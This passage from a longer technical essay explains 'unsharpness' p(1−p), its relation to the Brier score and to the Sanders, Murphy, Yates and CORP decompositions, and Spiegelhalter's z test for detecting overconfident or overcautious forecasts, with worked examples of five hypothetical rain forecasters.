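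This formula also shows why two common senses of "sharp", having varied forecasts and having a low U, disagree about the desert forecaster who says 0.01 every day. Her forecasts have no variance, so her U equals p̄(1 − p̄), which is only 0.0099. U is low when the event is rare or nearly certain, and also when the forecasts vary a lot. If two forecasters cover the same cases and have the same average forecast, the first term is the same for both, so the one whose forecasts vary more has the lower U.

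### Splitting the squared error

What a forecaster expects to score and what she does score are different things, and a short identity connects them. Start from the squared error and use y² = y:

(p − y)² = y − 2py + p² = y(1 − 2p) + p².

Now write the y on the right as p + (y − p):

For a forecast probability p and an outcome y that is either 0 or 1, the squared error is (p − y)² = p(1 − 2p) + p² + (y − p)(1 − 2p) = p(1 − p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p).

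The squared error of a forecast p is the sum of two parts. The first, p(1 − p), depends only on the forecast. The second is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, multiplied by 1 − 2p. Suppose the forecast probability of rain is 0.8, so the first part is 0.16. If it rains, the second part is 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12 and the squared error is 0.04. If it stays dry, the second part is (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.48 and the squared error is 0.64. If it rains on 80% of such days, the second part averages 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.

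Averaging over all forecasts gives

Brier score = U + average of (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The last term, the mean of (y − p)(1 − 2p), is the score gap, the Brier score minus U. If the forecaster is calibrated, y − p averages zero among the cases that received any given p. Those cases all have the same 1 − 2p, so the product also averages zero in every group and the Brier score equals U. This holds even if days with very different chances of rain share a forecast.

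In a finite sample, the observed shares will differ slightly from the forecasts even if the forecaster is calibrated, so her Brier score equals U only in expectation. David Spiegelhalter's *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials* (1986) gives the expected value and variance of the Brier score when the forecast probabilities are correct, which are the basis of a test for calibration.

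The rain forecaster's Brier score exceeds her U by 0.173 − 0.149 = 0.024. Her 0.1 days contribute nothing to this gap, because it rained on exactly a tenth of them. Her 0.4 days contribute 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.006, and her 0.8 days contribute 0.2 × (−0.15) × (−0.6) = 0.018. After her forecasts were corrected to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.65, her Brier score and U were both 0.166. As she merged those groups, both rose to 0.221, because merging keeps the average forecast the same but reduces the variance.

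A forecaster's Brier score can equal her U even if her forecasts are not calibrated. A forecast of exactly 0.5 has 1 − 2p = 0, so it adds nothing to the gap between the two scores even if it is badly wrong. If she says 0.5 every day and it rains on 90% of them, her Brier score and her U are both 0.25.

Medical statisticians have used the identity to predict how poorer data will reduce a model's accuracy. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) considers a model fitted to an imprecise measurement, such as self-reported weight instead of weight on a scale. The imprecise measurement has a weaker link to the outcome, so the fitted model gives less extreme probabilities, which raises both U and the expected Brier score. This assumes that the model stays calibrated, which is reasonable if the same kind of measurement is used to fit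 and apply it. In the paper's simulations, a model fitted to one kind of measurement and applied to another could lose its calibration, and then U alone no longer gives the expected score.

### Other names for it

"Unsharpness" describes this quantity but is not a standard term in forecasting. Luijken and colleagues call it the "refinement component" of the Brier score and trace this decomposition of the score to Spiegelhalter and to a 1985 paper by Gail Blattenberger and Frank Lad. Other papers, including *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) and *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), use "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts. The two meanings are opposed, so a forecaster who always states the base rate has the highest refinement possible for a calibrated forecaster in the first sense and zero refinement in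 the second.

"Refinement" is another term, based on DeGroot and Fienberg's idea of a more refined forecaster. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) uses a refinement term that rises as forecasts become more refined, and calculates it from the share of events observed at each forecast value. Under the Brier score, this term equals −U for a calibrated forecaster, whose forecasts match those shares, but not for other forecasters. "Sharpness" is not always the opposite of U, since some writers, including Sun and colleagues, use it for resolution. Physicists use "unsharpness" for noisy quantum measurements. *Measurement sharpness and disturbance tradeoff* (Saberian, Akhtarshenas and Shahbeigi, 2023) shows that for one simple two-outcome kind, unsharpness equals 1 − s², where s runs from 0 to 1. This is the same as 4p(1 −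 p) if p = (1 + s)/2.

### Five forecasters

Suppose it rains on 300 of 1,000 days, and five forecasters cover all of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts (share of days) | Share of wet days | U | Brier score | Calibration loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (100%) | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 (60%), 0.6 (40%) | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 (65%), 0.82 (35%) | 0.02, 0.82 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
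| D | 0 (60%), 0.75 (40%) | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.2 (60%), 0.45 (40%) | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

Calibration loss here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the share of wet days in its group.

A, B and C are all perfectly calibrated, so each has an ECE of zero and a Brier score equal to U. A knows only the base rate. B can tell 600 mostly dry days from 400 mostly wet ones, so her U is 0.060 lower than A's. C has better evidence, perhaps a second weather station. She gives a 2% chance of rain on 650 days, 13 of which are wet, and an 82% chance on 350 days, 287 of which are wet.

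D and E sort the days into the same two groups as B but give each group the wrong probability. Both are off by 0.1 in the drier group and by 0.15 in the wetter one. D moves B's forecasts away from the base rate, from 0.1 to 0 and from 0.6 to 0.75, and E moves them towards it, to 0.2 and 0.45. The ECE depends on the absolute error and the calibration loss on the squared error, so D and E have the same value on both. Their Brier scores are also equal, at 0.165, which is B's 0.150 plus the calibration loss of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015.

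D's U is 0.075 and E's is 0.195, but both get a Brier score of 0.165. U is the Brier score a forecaster would get if her forecasts were right, so D scores worse than her forecasts implied, with a score gap of +0.090, and E scores better, with a gap of −0.030. The two mistakes have different consequences for anyone using the forecasts. D rules out rain on 600 days, and it rains on 60 of them. E never puts the chance of rain above 45%, although it rains on 240 of the 400 days in her wetter group.

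The gap for E is the sum of two terms with opposite signs. Her 0.2 forecasts contribute 0.6 × (−0.1) × 0.6 = −0.036, as one would expect from someone too cautious. Her 0.45 forecasts contribute 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.1 = +0.006, because 0.45 is below one half but it rains 60% of the time when she gives that forecast. She has pulled the forecast towards the base rate and past one half, so under the identity it counts as slight overconfidence that it would stay dry.

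U does not rank the five forecasters by quality. D is nearly as sharp as C, who has much better evidence, and sharper than B, whose Brier score is better than D's.

### Forecasts with several outcomes

If the forecast gives probabilities p₁ to p_K to K possible outcomes, the same reasoning applies to each one. The Brier score in its original form adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes, so the score that the forecaster expects is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k), which is

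1 − Σ p_k².

For a forecast over K outcomes, 1 − Σpₖ² ranges from 0 when one outcome is certain to 1 − 1/K when all outcomes are equally likely. With two outcomes it equals 2p(1 − p), so it has to be halved for comparison with p(1 − p). It is also the probability that two independent draws from the forecast distribution differ. For a forecast of 70% dry, 20% rain and 10% snow, that probability is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46.

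Many studies of classifiers use only the top probability, here 0.7, and whether the top answer was right. This treats the forecast as a yes-or-no event with p(1 − p) = 0.21 and ignores how the remaining 30% is divided. If all of it went to rain, the top probability would still be 0.7, but the full measure would fall from 0.46 to 0.42.

### Entropy and the logarithmic score

U belongs to the Brier score, and every other proper score has its own counterpart, which is the score an honest forecaster expects by her own lights. For the logarithmic score it is the entropy of the forecast,

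H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which runs from 0 for a certain forecast to 0.693 for a forecast of one half. The identity carries over as well. The logarithmic score of a forecast is

H(p) + (p − y) ln(p/(1 − p)).

In the Brier version, the weight on p − y is 2p − 1, which stays between −1 and 1. In the log-loss version, the weight is the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit in size as p approaches 0 or 1. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the split of a proper score into calibration and sharpness from classification to forecasts of any kind of outcome.

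Under the logarithmic score, D and E are no longer tied. E's score is 0.504 and the entropy is 0.576, so she again does better than she should expect. D's score is infinite, because she gave rain a probability of zero on 60 days when it rained.

The same comparison exists for language models, which generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss, the average logarithmic score it gets on documents written by others. It describes text from underconfident models as having too much entropy and appearing incoherent, and text from overconfident models as having too little and appearing repetitive. Rain forecasters' U and Brier score come from the same days, but a language model's entropy comes from text it generates and its log loss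 from text other people wrote, so a small error early in a generated text can lead the model into passages unlike those it was trained on. Earlier work from 2020 found that entropy per step matches the log loss at the start of a text and rises above it as the text goes on. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that the mismatch can keep growing with the length of the text even if the model is close to the true distribution.

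### Syrjänen's Gini-based measure

Syrjänen proposes a measure built on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here the probabilities play the part of incomes, and a forecast is sharp if a few outcomes hold most of the probability. Sort the n probabilities from smallest to largest and call the j-th one p₍ⱼ₎. Then

S = Σ p₍ⱼ₎ × (2j − n − 1)/(n − 1).

S is 0 if all outcomes are equally likely and 1 if one is certain. If a forecast rules out some of four outcomes and treats the rest as equally likely, S is 1/3 when it rules out one and 2/3 when it rules out two. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always raises S.

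Syrjänen's examples show that entropy and S can disagree about which forecast is sharper. A forecast that splits its probability evenly between two of four outcomes has an S of 0.667 and an entropy of 1 bit. One that gives the four outcomes 0, 0.05, 0.27 and 0.68 is sharper by S, which rises to 0.753, but less sharp by entropy, which rises to 1.105 bits because it is more sensitive to small probabilities spread over extra outcomes. The sum of squares agrees with S here, since 1 − Σp² falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Variance is another option if the four outcomes are numbers from 0 to 3, but it depends on how far apart the likely outcomes are. A forecast of 10% for 0 and 90% for 3 has a variance of 0.81, while an even split between 2 and 3 has a variance of only 0.25, even though its probability is much less concentrated.

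For a yes-or-no event, S reduces to |2p − 1|, so p(1 − p) = (1 − S²)/4. The two measures therefore rank any two single forecasts the same way, but their averages can rank two forecasters differently.

| Forecaster | U (lower is sharper) | Mean entropy (lower is sharper) | Mean S (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.464 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.064 | 0.229 | 0.85 |
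| D | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.195 | 0.576 | 0.40 |

C is sharper than D by U and by S, but D is very slightly sharper by entropy, which gives extra credit for forecasts of exactly 0. A and E tie on S because all their forecasts are below one half, where |2p − 1| equals 1 − 2p. The average therefore depends only on the mean forecast, which is 0.30 for both. Averaging S gives E no credit for separating the days, but U gives her some because p(1 − p) is curved.

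### Temperatures, wind speeds and other quantities

When the forecast is a distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the counterpart of U is the average variance of the forecast distributions. If those distributions are right, the expected squared error of their means equals that average variance, just as a calibrated rain forecaster's expected Brier score equals U.

Researchers more often report a measure in the units of the predicted quantity, such as the average width of their prediction intervals. *ImmuVis* (2026), which presents a model for tissue images that record the amounts of 40 protein markers, uses the average predicted standard deviation. It reports values of 0.046, 0.048 and 0.041 for three versions of the model, alongside the calibration error for each marker. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* plots a histogram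 of the predicted uncertainties and marks the mean. The sharpest method it compares, a random forest, was poorly calibrated.

The standard deviation could also be considered the counterpart of U for forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. The usual proper score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For any temperature x, the forecast distribution gives a probability F(x) that tomorrow will be no warmer than x, and this probability has a squared error once the outcome is known. The CRPS adds up these squared errors over all values of x. An honest forecaster therefore expects a score equal to the sum of F(x)(1 − F(x)) over all x, which is p(1 − p) added up over every threshold. For a normal distribution, this is 0.56 times the standard deviation.

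Measuring sharpness by variance instead of standard deviation can change which forecaster looks sharper. Suppose one forecaster issues bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 degrees on half the days and 4 degrees on the other half, and another uses 3 degrees every day. Their average standard deviations are equal, and so are the average CRPS values they expect. But their average variances are 10 and 9, so the second forecaster looks sharper by variance.

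## Where does unsharpness sit among the standard breakdowns of the Brier score?

The Brier score is U plus the score gap, and U depends only on the forecasts. Most forecasters use breakdowns that also depend on the outcomes. They group days with the same forecast, find the share of wet days in each group, and compute the terms from those shares. U equals one of these terms only when the forecaster is calibrated.

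### Sanders' split

Take a group of days with the same forecast p, and let q be the share of those days on which it rained. The average squared error in the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The same algebra showed that the Brier score is proper, except that q is now an observed share instead of a belief. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses it as the first step in a short proof of the standard breakdowns. If w is the group's share of all days, averaging over the groups gives

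Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

The first sum is the calibration loss. The second is the within-group variance, which is the average variance of outcomes within groups. It is zero if every group is all wet or all dry, and it depends on how the forecaster sorts the days, not on the probabilities she assigns to the groups. Sanders published this split in 1963.

U is Σ w p(1 − p), which is the same formula with the stated forecasts in place of the observed shares. If the forecaster is calibrated, p equals q in every group, so U equals the within-group variance. If she isn't, the two differ by

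U − within-group variance = Σ w (p − q)(1 − p − q).

The difference between U and the within-group variance depends on p − q, while the calibration loss depends on the square of p − q. A small miscalibration can therefore change U a lot while barely affecting the Brier score. If a forecaster says 0.05 on days when it rains 15% of the time, her calibration loss is only 0.01, but her U is 0.048 and the within-group variance is 0.128.

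### Murphy's split

Ten years later Murphy split the within-group variance itself. U equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the forecasts, and the same step works for the observed shares. With ȳ for the base rate,

Σ w q(1 − q) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w(q − ȳ)².

The last sum is resolution, so

Brier score = calibration loss − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The term ȳ(1 − ȳ) is the base-rate variance, which most authors call "uncertainty". It is the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate, and the forecaster cannot change it. She gets a better score than that if her resolution is larger than her calibration loss.

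Here are both splits for three of the five forecasters who covered the same 1,000 days. B is calibrated, D exaggerates B's forecasts, and E pulls them towards the base rate.

| | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.195 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Within-group variance | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Base-rate variance | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
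| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

All three forecasters group the days in the same way, so they have the same within-group variance and resolution. D and E also have the same calibration loss and differ only in their values of U, so neither split distinguishes the forecaster who exaggerates from the one who is too timid.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers. It uses the Brier scores of the forecasts as issued, of the forecasts after each is replaced with its group's share, and of a constant forecast of the base rate. For D, these scores are 0.165, 0.150 and 0.210. The calibration loss is the first minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second.

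This form of the split doesn't require the base rate as the benchmark. Siegert applied it to forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using the CRPS. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees against the historical distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Summers had been getting warmer, and the simple forecast already reflected part of that trend.

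### When sharpness can stand in for resolution

For a calibrated forecaster, resolution is the base-rate variance minus U. Lowering U while staying calibrated therefore raises resolution by the same amount, which is why the rule "maximise sharpness subject to calibration" works. According to Pohle, Alexander Tsyplakov proved the rule in 2011 for forecasts that are calibrated at every stated value, but doubted its practical use because such forecasts are hard to achieve.

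Pohle gives an example of the problem. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured from the seasonal normal, is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster always forecasts the normal temperature, so she is calibrated and has a mean squared error of 2. Another forecasts the reading of an instrument that measures the predictable part with some noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, the second forecaster's resolution is 0.67 and her calibration loss is 0.17, so her mean squared error is 2 − 0.67 + 0.17 = 1.5.

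The second forecaster is miscalibrated because high readings are partly noise, so the temperature tends to be lower than they indicate. The sharpness rule would exclude her, even though her forecasts are better than those of the forecaster who ignores the instrument. (They would be worse if the noise had a variance above 1.) Pohle proposes instead to minimise calibration loss and maximise resolution together, which is the same as minimising the score.

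### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score for forecasts with finitely many outcomes has a decomposition like Murphy's. A score is strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. DeGroot and Fienberg already had a similar result for yes-or-no events, but Bröcker thought few atmospheric scientists knew of it.

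The general split uses two quantities. The first is the score an honest forecaster expects, which is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and the entropy for the logarithmic score. The second is the extra penalty she expects for stating p when the true probability is q, which is (p − q)² for the Brier score. The calibration loss is the average extra penalty for stating the forecast instead of the group's share, and resolution is the average extra penalty for stating the base rate instead of the group's share.

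Under the logarithmic score, E's 0.504 equals a calibration loss of 0.040, minus a resolution of 0.147, plus a base-rate entropy of 0.611. D has the same resolution and base-rate entropy, so her infinite score comes entirely from calibration loss.

Bröcker also extends refinement to forecasters who aren't calibrated and shows that the more refined of two forecasters has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

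### Yates' covariance split

Yates' split doesn't group the days at all. It treats the Brier score as the mean squared difference between two lists of numbers, the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = Var(y) + Var(p) + (p̄ − ȳ)² − 2 Cov(p, y).

Var(y) is the base-rate variance again, and (p̄ − ȳ)² is the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate. The covariance is positive if forecasts tend to be higher on wet days than on dry ones. Yates considered it central to forecasting skill. Unlike resolution, it depends on the direction of the relationship, so stating 1 − p instead of p turns a positive covariance negative.

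| | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Variance of forecasts | 0.060 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Covariance | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Variance mismatch | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.113 |
| Covariance deficit | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.052 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

This split does separate D from E because, like U, it includes the variance of the forecasts. If the average forecast matches the base rate, as it does for all three, the score gap is 2 × (Var(p) − Cov(p, y)), which is positive for D and negative for E.

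The variance of the forecasts is awkward to interpret because it adds to the Brier score but is also needed for covariance with the outcomes, and covariance lowers the score. Yates therefore advised minimising the variance for a given covariance, and called anything above that minimum "excess" variance. In his study of 38 people forecasting college basketball games, the variance of the forecasts was about ten times the minimum.

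*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* regroups the terms to remove this difficulty. Writing σ for a standard deviation, it gives

Brier score = (σ_p − σ_y)² + 2(σ_p σ_y − Cov(p, y)) + (p̄ − ȳ)².

None of the three terms can be negative, and all three are zero only for a forecaster who is always certain and right. The first term is the variance mismatch, which is zero if the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes. The second is the covariance deficit in the table.

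A variance mismatch is not necessarily a fault. B is perfectly calibrated but has a mismatch of 0.046, while D, who exaggerates, has a mismatch of only 0.008. Outcomes are all 0 or 1, so calibrated forecasts vary less than the outcomes unless the forecaster is never wrong. If B spread her forecasts out to remove the mismatch, her covariance deficit would grow by more than 0.046, and her Brier score would get worse.

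### What bins do to the numbers

Murphy's split is exact if the forecasts take only a few values. Otherwise the analyst has to put them into bins, and the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because forecasts within a bin differ. The choice of method can matter much more than this discrepancy. Siegert also turned the summer forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether each summer would be warmer than the last. For the same forecasts and outcomes, the calibration loss was 0.022 and the resolution 0.125 with five bins, but 0.010 and 0.113 with a smooth logistic curve.

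Binning also introduces a bias. Chance differences in small groups inflate the calibration loss, as they do the ECE, and they inflate resolution by making the groups look more distinct than they are. The inflation is roughly the sum of q(1 − q) over the groups, divided by the number of forecasts, so it grows as the analyst adds groups. If every forecast had its own group, every share would be 0 or 1, resolution would be at its maximum, and the calibration loss would equal the whole Brier score, however good the forecasts were.

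An earlier paper by Siegert (2013), *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measures the bias in a simulation with 250 forecasts and six possible values. The true calibration loss was 0.034 and the true resolution was 0.029. Over 100 runs, the usual estimates of both were too high by about 0.003 on average, or roughly a tenth. A correction by Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker reduced the average error to about −0.001 for calibration loss and −0.0003 for resolution. However, the corrected estimates vary slightly more from sample to sample and can be negative, which is impossible for the true values.

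### CORP: a rising curve instead of bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, replaced bins chosen by the analyst with a fitted curve. Their method, CORP, assumes only that the chance of rain never falls as the forecast rises, and uses the curve with this property that best fits the outcomes.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds that curve. Suppose the forecasts on six days were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and it rained on the second, fifth and sixth. The algorithm starts with each day in its own group, so the shares of rainy days are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The share falls from the second day to the third, so the algorithm merges those two days and gives both a share of 1/2. The fourth day's share of 0 is still lower, so it merges that day too, which gives all three a share of 1/3. The shares are now 0, 1/3, 1/3,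 1/3, 1, 1, and the algorithm stops because they never fall.

The breakdown then compares the Brier scores of the original forecasts (0.193), the fitted shares (0.111) and the base rate of one half (0.25). Miscalibration is 0.193 − 0.111 = 0.082, discrimination is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139, and uncertainty is 0.25. These are CORP's names for calibration loss, resolution and base-rate variance. The three terms are never negative, and miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty always equals the original forecasts' score exactly. The same method works for any proper score.

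The main attraction of CORP is that two analysts with the same data will get the same answer. When Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, the calibration curve for one forecasting method changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. In their simulations, CORP's curve was closer to the true curve than the binned curves were at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat and the analyst used very few bins.

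CORP and Murphy's split give the same numbers when the forecasts take only a few values and the observed shares rise with them, as they do for B, D and E. They differ when forecasts point the wrong way. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that always gives the opposite of the true answer has the highest possible resolution in Murphy's split. CORP gives it no discrimination, because the best curve that never falls is a flat line at the base rate, and counts its whole excess over the base-rate score as miscalibration.

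CORP does not remove the sampling problem. In the example, its estimate that forecasts of 0.6 and above mean certain rain rests on two wet days, which is obviously too confident. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that the fit can be optimistic in finite samples, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, leaves possible biases in such estimates to future work. Resin extends CORP to classifiers with many classes and uses it to show that one popular recalibration method lowered miscalibration but more than doubled the Brier score on a standard image dataset. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plot discrimination against miscalibration, with lines joining points that have the same score, so a reader can see when a method lowers miscalibration but worsens the score.

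### One word, several quantities

Authors use "sharpness" for at least four of these quantities. Pohle says that Sanders used the word for the within-group variance, and that it took on its narrower meaning after Gneiting and colleagues' 2007 paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) use it for resolution, as Sun and colleagues do.

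| Quantity | Direction | Other names | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Low is sharp | "Refinement component" in Luijken and colleagues | Forecasts |
| Variance of forecasts | High is sharp | "Refinement" in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* and *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*; "sharpness" in *Radar Maxima* | Forecasts |
| Within-group variance | Low is good | "Sharpness" in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*; "Sanders resolution" in Yates | Forecasts, outcomes, and bins or a fitted curve |
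| Resolution | High is good | "Sharpness term" in Bröcker; "discrimination" in Resin | Forecasts, outcomes, and bins or a fitted curve |
| Calibration loss | Low is good | "Reliability" in Siegert; "miscalibration" in Resin | Forecasts, outcomes, and bins or a fitted curve |

The two meanings of "sharpness" can rank forecasters in opposite order. B is a better forecaster than A, who knows only the base rate, but B has less "sharpness" than A if the word means within-group variance (0.150 against 0.210) and more if it means resolution (0.060 against 0). *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* describes its "sharpness" as a measure of how informative the predictions are, although by its own formula a higher value means less informative predictions.

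### What each quantity needs

U is by far the easiest to compute because it needs neither outcomes nor bins, and it has none of the bias that comes from small groups. The Brier score, the score gap and Yates' terms need outcomes but no bins. An analyst can use U to find the resolution only if the forecasts are calibrated, which she can't check without outcomes. Pohle thinks sharpness may still be crucial in practice when each forecast is a whole distribution, because estimating resolution then means estimating how outcomes are distributed for every forecast distribution.

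U also has an advantage when the forecasts are about unrelated questions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) studies a tournament whose questions ranged from elections to disease counts. A base rate means little for such a mixture, because it depends on how the organisers worded each question. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to whatever ends up happening, on every question. If the organisers worded every question so that the answer is yes, the base rate is 1 and her resolution is 0. If they worded half of them so that the answer is no, the base rate is one half and her resolution is 0.25, the highest possible. Her Brier score is 0.04 and her U is 0.16 under either wording, since p(1 − p) doesn't change when p becomes 1 − p. Merkle and Hartman avoid the problem by averaging the terms over many random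 ways of matching up the answers to different questions.

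## Can unsharpness show that a model is too cautious?

Unsharpness alone can't show that a model is too cautious, because a high U may also mean that the events are hard to predict. Once the outcomes are known, the analyst can subtract U from the Brier score to get the score gap, which is the average of (y − p)(1 − 2p). A positive gap means that the outcomes were less predictable than the forecasts implied, so the model was overconfident. A negative gap means that they were more predictable, so the model was underconfident.

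D has a gap of +0.090 and E has a gap of −0.030. D forecast a 0% chance of rain on 60% of days, and it rained on 10% of them, which contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.060 to her gap. She forecast a 75% chance on the other 40%, and it rained on 60% of those, which contributes 0.4 × (−0.15) × (−0.5) = 0.030. Both contributions are positive because both forecasts were too extreme. E's gap is negative because her forecasts were too cautious, and she can learn this from two averages, without sorting her forecasts into bins.

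### How the gap changes with caution

Suppose that an event happens 90% of the time and a forecaster gives it the same probability every time.

| Forecast p | U | Brier score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0925 | +0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
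| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | +0.10 |

Mild caution changes the gap much more than it changes the Brier score. If an event's true probability is 0.9, forecasting 0.8 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, the square of the error, but moves the expected gap by 0.06.

The size of the gap doesn't measure how cautious the forecaster is. The gap is most negative when her forecast is 0.7, halfway between one half and the true frequency, and it shrinks to zero as her forecast falls to one half. Below one half it turns positive, because she favours the less likely outcome. The gap also has a much wider range on the overconfident side. It can reach +1, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, but it can't go below −0.125, the gap of someone who gives a 75% chance to events that always happen.

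### Spiegelhalter's z

A gap can also arise by luck. Spiegelhalter's test divides the total gap by the standard deviation it would have if the forecasts were right:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p).

If the forecasts are right, each y − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p). Multiplying y − p by 1 − 2p multiplies its variance by (1 − 2p)², and the variances of independent events add. A calibrated forecaster's z is therefore close to standard normal when there are many forecasts, and it falls outside ±2 only about one time in twenty. E's gap over 1,000 days gives a z of −5.0, which is very unlikely to be luck. The same gap over 20 days would give −0.7.

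The basketball pundit in the Stata manual is in the second position. His Brier score over 20 games was 0.183 and his U was 0.206, so his gap was −0.023. Stata reports a z of −0.63. The negative gap suggests caution, but a calibrated pundit would get a z at least that low about 26% of the time. If his gap stayed the same, he would need to forecast roughly 200 games before z reached −2.

The gap can be split in two to show where it comes from:

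gap = (ȳ − p̄)(1 − 2p̄) + 2 × (Var(p) − Cov(p, y)).

The first term comes from getting the overall level wrong, and the second from varying the forecasts too much or too little. The pundit's average forecast was 0.4785, and the teams won 65% of the games. This large miss contributes only +0.007 because his average was close to one half, which makes 1 − 2p̄ nearly zero. The second term is 0.088 − 0.118 = −0.030. It is negative because the share of wins rose faster than his forecasts did.

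Stata's manual treats another statistic from the same games, Yates' excess variance, as a possible sign of overconfidence rather than caution. Here, it is the variance of the forecasts within the won games and within the lost games. The pundit's was 0.0285, and the manual suggests that a forecaster above 0.01 or 0.02 "may be attempting more than is possible". But a high excess variance is poor evidence of overconfidence, because Forecaster B is perfectly calibrated and hers is 0.043.

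The p-value in Stata's output is the probability of a z at least as high as the one observed, so it is small only for overconfident forecasters. E's p-value would be almost exactly 1, and someone looking only for small p-values would find nothing wrong with her forecasts. To test for caution, the analyst has to look at the lower tail or at both tails.

Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, used both tails to test forecasts of whether repeats of published experiments would reach statistical significance. Their simplest model took each original result at face value and implied that about 55 of 73 psychology studies would succeed. Only 24 did, and z was 10.0. When they shrank the original effects towards zero and allowed for differences between the original and repeat studies, z fell to 5.2, so the model was still far too confident.

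Pawel and Held also examined a prediction market on 21 social-science studies, where people traded on the outcomes and the prices served as probabilities. The expected number of successes from the prices was 13.3, and 13 studies succeeded. The market's Brier score was 0.114 and its z was −2.0 (p = 0.044). Every study that succeeded had a higher price than every study that failed, so the traders could have set more extreme prices. Pawel and Held call the test result weak evidence of miscalibration, which seems right for 21 studies. A similar market on 18 economics studies had a z of +1.5, in the overconfident direction.

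The sign of z is easy to misread. For predicted risks below one half, a positive z means the risks are too low and a negative z means they are too high. If a model gives patients a 10% risk and 20% of them fall ill, the gap is 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.08. If it gives them a 20% risk and 10% fall ill, the gap is −0.06. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of models that predict high blood pressure, interprets the signs the other way round. A doctor who adjusted the model according to that interpretation would make the errors in both examples worse.

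### A simulation of forecasters' expected scores

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a Metaculus post, examines what a difference between realised and expected scores reveals about a forecaster. It reports 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the forecasters are simulated, the results are not evidence about how cautious real ones are.

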